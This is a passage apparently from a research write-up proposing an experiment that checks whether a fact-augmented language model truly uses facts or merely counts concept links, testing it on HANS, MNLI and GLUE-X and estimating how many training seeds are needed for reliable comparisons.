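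HANS would be a particularly good test for a model that counts links. For example, "The senators mentioned the artist" does not entail "The artist mentioned the senators". But a system that looks up links between these two sentences finds the same concepts, and so the same number of links, as it would if the first sentence were paired with itself, which is an entailment. A model that has learned to treat many links as a sign of entailment will get the swapped pair wrong.

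Researchers could train the same system with real facts, with random facts and with no facts, then compare the three versions on MNLI, HANS and the other inference datasets in GLUE-X. If real facts improve understanding, the version trained with them should keep its MNLI lead on the other datasets. If the model is counting links instead, that lead should shrink or reverse on HANS. The version with random facts would again separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the extra module.

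Such an experiment would need many runs because HANS scores vary widely between seeds. *UNMASK* reports a spread of about 10 points for BERT. If that is the standard deviation between runs, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 6.3 points with five runs each and 2.5 points with 32. With the usual five seeds, even a 12-point difference could be due to chance.
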